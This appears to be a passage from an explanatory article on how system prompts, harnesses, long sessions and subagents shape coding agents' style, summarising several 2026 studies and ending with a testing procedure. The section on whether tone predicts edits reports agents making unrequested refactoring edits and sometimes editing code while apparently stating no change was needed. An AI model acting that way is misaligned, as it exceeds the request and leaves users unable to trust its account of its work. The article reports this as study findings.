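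A system prompt line that corrects one model's style can overcorrect a new model's. Suppose the old model's final messages average 240 words, and the line "be much more concise" halves them to 120, which is what the developer wants. The new model averages 120 words without the line. If the line still halves the length, the messages shrink to 60 words and may leave out something the user needs to know.

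A line that gives a target, such as "about 120 words", should be safer because it specifies the same result for both models. But a fixed target can be too short for difficult tasks, which is one reason to be cautious about numeric limits.

A correction can also become too weak for a new model. Opus 5's replies are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models, so a line that kept Opus 4.8 brief may not be enough. A new model may also take an old line more literally. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 might report fewer bugs if a code-review prompt asks only for high-severity issues. The developer would see a short review without knowing what it omitted.

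### Small averages can hide large changes

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much a harness changes a model's answers. It measured safety, so it applies to style only by analogy, but it shows how misleading an average can be.

Gringras gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the same questions in four setups:

- direct: the model answers in a single call
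- ReAct: the model reasons in a loop and can use simple tools, such as a calculator
- multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it
- map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results

The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench) and agreement with a user's opinions. After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 answers. The table gives the percentage that counted as safe. An answer to an opinion question counted as safe if the model didn't simply side with the user.

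| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 64.2 |
| Opinions, five models | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| Opinions, Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| Opinions, Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

On average, ReAct and the multi-agent setup each lowered the score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating setups as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The choice of setup explained 0.5% of the variation in the answers, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

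The effect of a setup depended heavily on the benchmark. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points but raised the score on refusals by 8.4. The effect also depended on the model. On the opinion questions, map-reduce seemed to make almost no difference on average, because a 16.8-point fall for Opus 4.6 and an 18.8-point rise for Llama 4 nearly cancelled out.

Changes can cancel out within a single benchmark too. In a control test with factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed 30.9% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so about 16% of the answers became wrong and about 15% became right.

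Much of map-reduce's harm probably occurred because the calls that answered parts of a question rarely included its multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored the options in a test of 200 questions, four models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, but Llama 4 recovered none.

In a further experiment, Gringras varied how strongly the instructions told the model to look for bias, while keeping the number of calls the same. The mildest wording changed each model's accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points compared with a direct call. The strongest wording affected models very differently, lowering accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22 points for Mistral Large 2.

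None of the four setups was a commercial coding agent. Each had its own internal prompts, so differences between setups could come from their structure or from the wording of those prompts. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus 4.6's results shrinks map-reduce's average effect to −5.6 points.

If style behaves similarly, a new harness could make an agent's reports of failures shorter and its reports of successes longer while leaving its average message length unchanged, so a developer should compare message lengths separately for each kind of task and each model.

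### Whether style instructions last through a session

Even a prompt that works in the first few turns may lose its influence later. Earlier research summarised in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that chat models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and could eventually revert to their default responses. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports the same problem in coding sessions with more than 15 tool calls and recommends short reminders during the session, but it gives no failure rates.

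McMillan measured the decline in Claude Code by instructing the agent, in a line of CLAUDE.md, to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the line, the agent wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions, so any use of it was a response to the instruction. Across 1,650 sessions, neither the length of the file nor the position of the line had a detectable effect on compliance.

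The order in which the agent wrote the functions did matter. With each further function, the odds of compliance (the chance that the agent complied divided by the chance that it didn't) fell by an average of 5.6%. If compliance starts at 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and ten functions later they are

4 × 0.944¹⁰ = 2.25

which means 69% compliance. The decline varied greatly by task. The same calculation gives 39% for building an analytics dashboard and no decline for adding a login system.

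These figures are based on an assumed steady decline, but much of the drop came within the first three or four functions. McMillan also noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs confirmation from another study. An agent may follow a rule about tone or brevity for a longer or shorter time than a rule about an arbitrary comment. Anthropic claims in its guide that Opus 5 follows instructions consistently throughout the context window, but the guide includes no figures.

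Agents fail to follow some instructions from the start. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions in project files with 6,541 commits by coding agents. The agents followed most of the instructions that could be checked, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. Reminding an agent later in a session may not help with instructions it never follows.

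A model's default personality can also change during a session. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied the history of real Claude Code and Codex sessions up to a chosen point and then asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might choose Python after a real coding session but say it had no preferences after meaningless filler text of the same length.

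In tests with one long session, the personality of 17 of 23 models shifted noticeably. Across 57 sessions, the shift appeared at the earliest checkpoint and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Compaction, in which the harness replaces older history with a summary, didn't reliably reverse it. Some models also wrote replies more than ten times as long when asked for a single command without tools. The size of the personality shift is uncertain because scores from different grading models differed even on the direction of the average change across sessions.

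A short reminder restored the original style in nearly every model. On several tests of output format, an unrelated message with the same structure worked just as well, so the interruption itself may be responsible for part of the effect. A developer who tests personality only in a fresh chat could misjudge how her agent sounds in actual use.

### When the instructions never reach the model

Sometimes an instruction seems to fade because the harness has stopped sending it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal agent called Paul that began referring to Paul as someone else. The software added Paul's description to the system prompt when the session began, but left it out whenever the session resumed.

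Fraile Navarro recreated the fault in Claude Code with Opus 4.5. The agent ignored the user or talked about Paul in the third person in 37 of 40 sessions when the harness sent the description only once, and in none of 20 when the harness sent it every turn. Each session included between one and 15 automated check-ins before the test message, and more check-ins didn't make failure more likely.

The conversation history can hide such a fault. After a friendly exchange with a person, the agent stayed in character in all 20 tests even though the description was gone. A style might likewise persist for a while because the model imitates its own earlier messages. Developers should therefore inspect the requests the harness sends before rewording an instruction that seems to have stopped working.

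Subagents also make style harder to predict. Barbaste and colleagues found that each type of subagent in Claude Code has its own prompt and can have its own tools and model. An instruction about brevity in the main prompt might not reach a subagent, and a subagent that runs on another model will also have different default habits. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes agent teams in which each member works in its own context window and the lead agent combines the results. The user may therefore notice a subagent's style mainly in its code comments and files.

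No one seems to have measured how often style instructions reach coding subagents. In Gringras's map-reduce setup, words from the system prompt appeared in every call that answered part of a question, but the answer options were nearly always missing. A subagent's input evidently depends on how the harness builds its request.

### Whether tone predicts edits

An agent that sounds deferential might seem less likely to make changes nobody asked for, and system prompts suggest that products differ in this way. In early 2026, Claude Code's prompt described "an interactive agent that helps users" and warned against surprising them with unrequested actions. A Codex prompt called it "bad to output your proposed solution in a message" when the model could implement the change instead. nilenso concludes that Codex favours finishing the task, while Claude Code favours the user's consent.

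Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, provide a partial test of this. They gave both agents small, clean programs and had a simulated developer ask for more refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) ten times in a row. Most of the improvement in quality came in the first turn. Yet across 3,000 turns, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times. These are the results for 50 short programs:

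| Model | Average first turn without edits | Lines changed before then, relative to the original program | Share of "no change needed" turns that included edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 times | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 times | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 times | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 times | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 times | 16.0% |

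Claude Code stopped sooner, as its prompt would suggest, but that didn't always mean fewer edits. When the requests continued, Opus 4.8 resumed editing, and these further edits amounted to 6.7 times the original program's length. Over all ten turns, its edits totaled about 16 times the original length, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5.

The agents' words also didn't reliably match their edits. On a set of larger student programs, Opus 4.8 made edits in 71.7% of the turns in which it seemed to say that no change was needed. This figure may overstate how often it contradicted itself, because the researchers identified such statements by searching for phrases, and a statement like "The code is now clean" could be accurate after an edit. When they checked how well the search identified turns without edits, they counted every flagged turn with an edit as a false positive, but they also counted those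 turns as evidence of contradiction.

The study didn't score warmth or praise, so it can't show whether a friendlier agent makes more unnecessary edits. It also ran each model only in its maker's harness, so either the model or the prompt could explain why Claude Code stopped sooner. A developer can check whether an agent respects the limits of a request by examining the changed files as well as the messages.

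### Testing a new deployment

A developer can find out which parts of her agent's style come from her prompt with a fairly simple test:

1. Choose about ten typical tasks. Include one where the user corrects the agent, one that runs for a long time, one that uses subagents and one where the code needs no changes.
2. Run them with a minimal prompt that explains the tools but doesn't mention style. Write this prompt out in full, because a kit's default can change.
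3. Run the same tasks with the deployment prompt, and keep the tools, project files and effort setting the same.
4. Remove one style line at a time and run the tasks again.
5. Repeat the whole procedure whenever the model changes.

For each run, she should record the lengths of the narration and the final message, the amount of praise, and the number of lines changed. She should also save the requests to check that every instruction reached the model. In the long task, she should compare early messages with late ones.

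Removing lines one at a time can miss the effect of repeated instructions. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing only one may change nothing, although removing both would make the messages much longer. She should therefore also test the prompt with all the related lines removed.

Each version of the prompt needs repeated runs. Suppose the length of a final message typically varies by 40 words between runs of the same task. With five runs of each of ten tasks, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is

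40 × √(2 / 50) = 8 words

so a line that shortens messages by 20 words should usually be detectable. With one run per task, the standard error would be about 18 words, and chance could easily hide the effect. Testing the minimal prompt, the full prompt and 12 versions with one line removed would take 14 × 50 = 700 runs. If that is too expensive, she can begin by removing groups of lines and test individual lines only in the groups that matter.

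In the earlier upgrade example, the old model wrote 240 words with the minimal prompt and 120 with the deployment prompt, while the new model wrote 120 and 60. If she tested only the deployment prompt, she would see that messages had become shorter but not why. With the minimal prompt, the new model already writes the 120 words she wants, so she should try deleting the line about concision.
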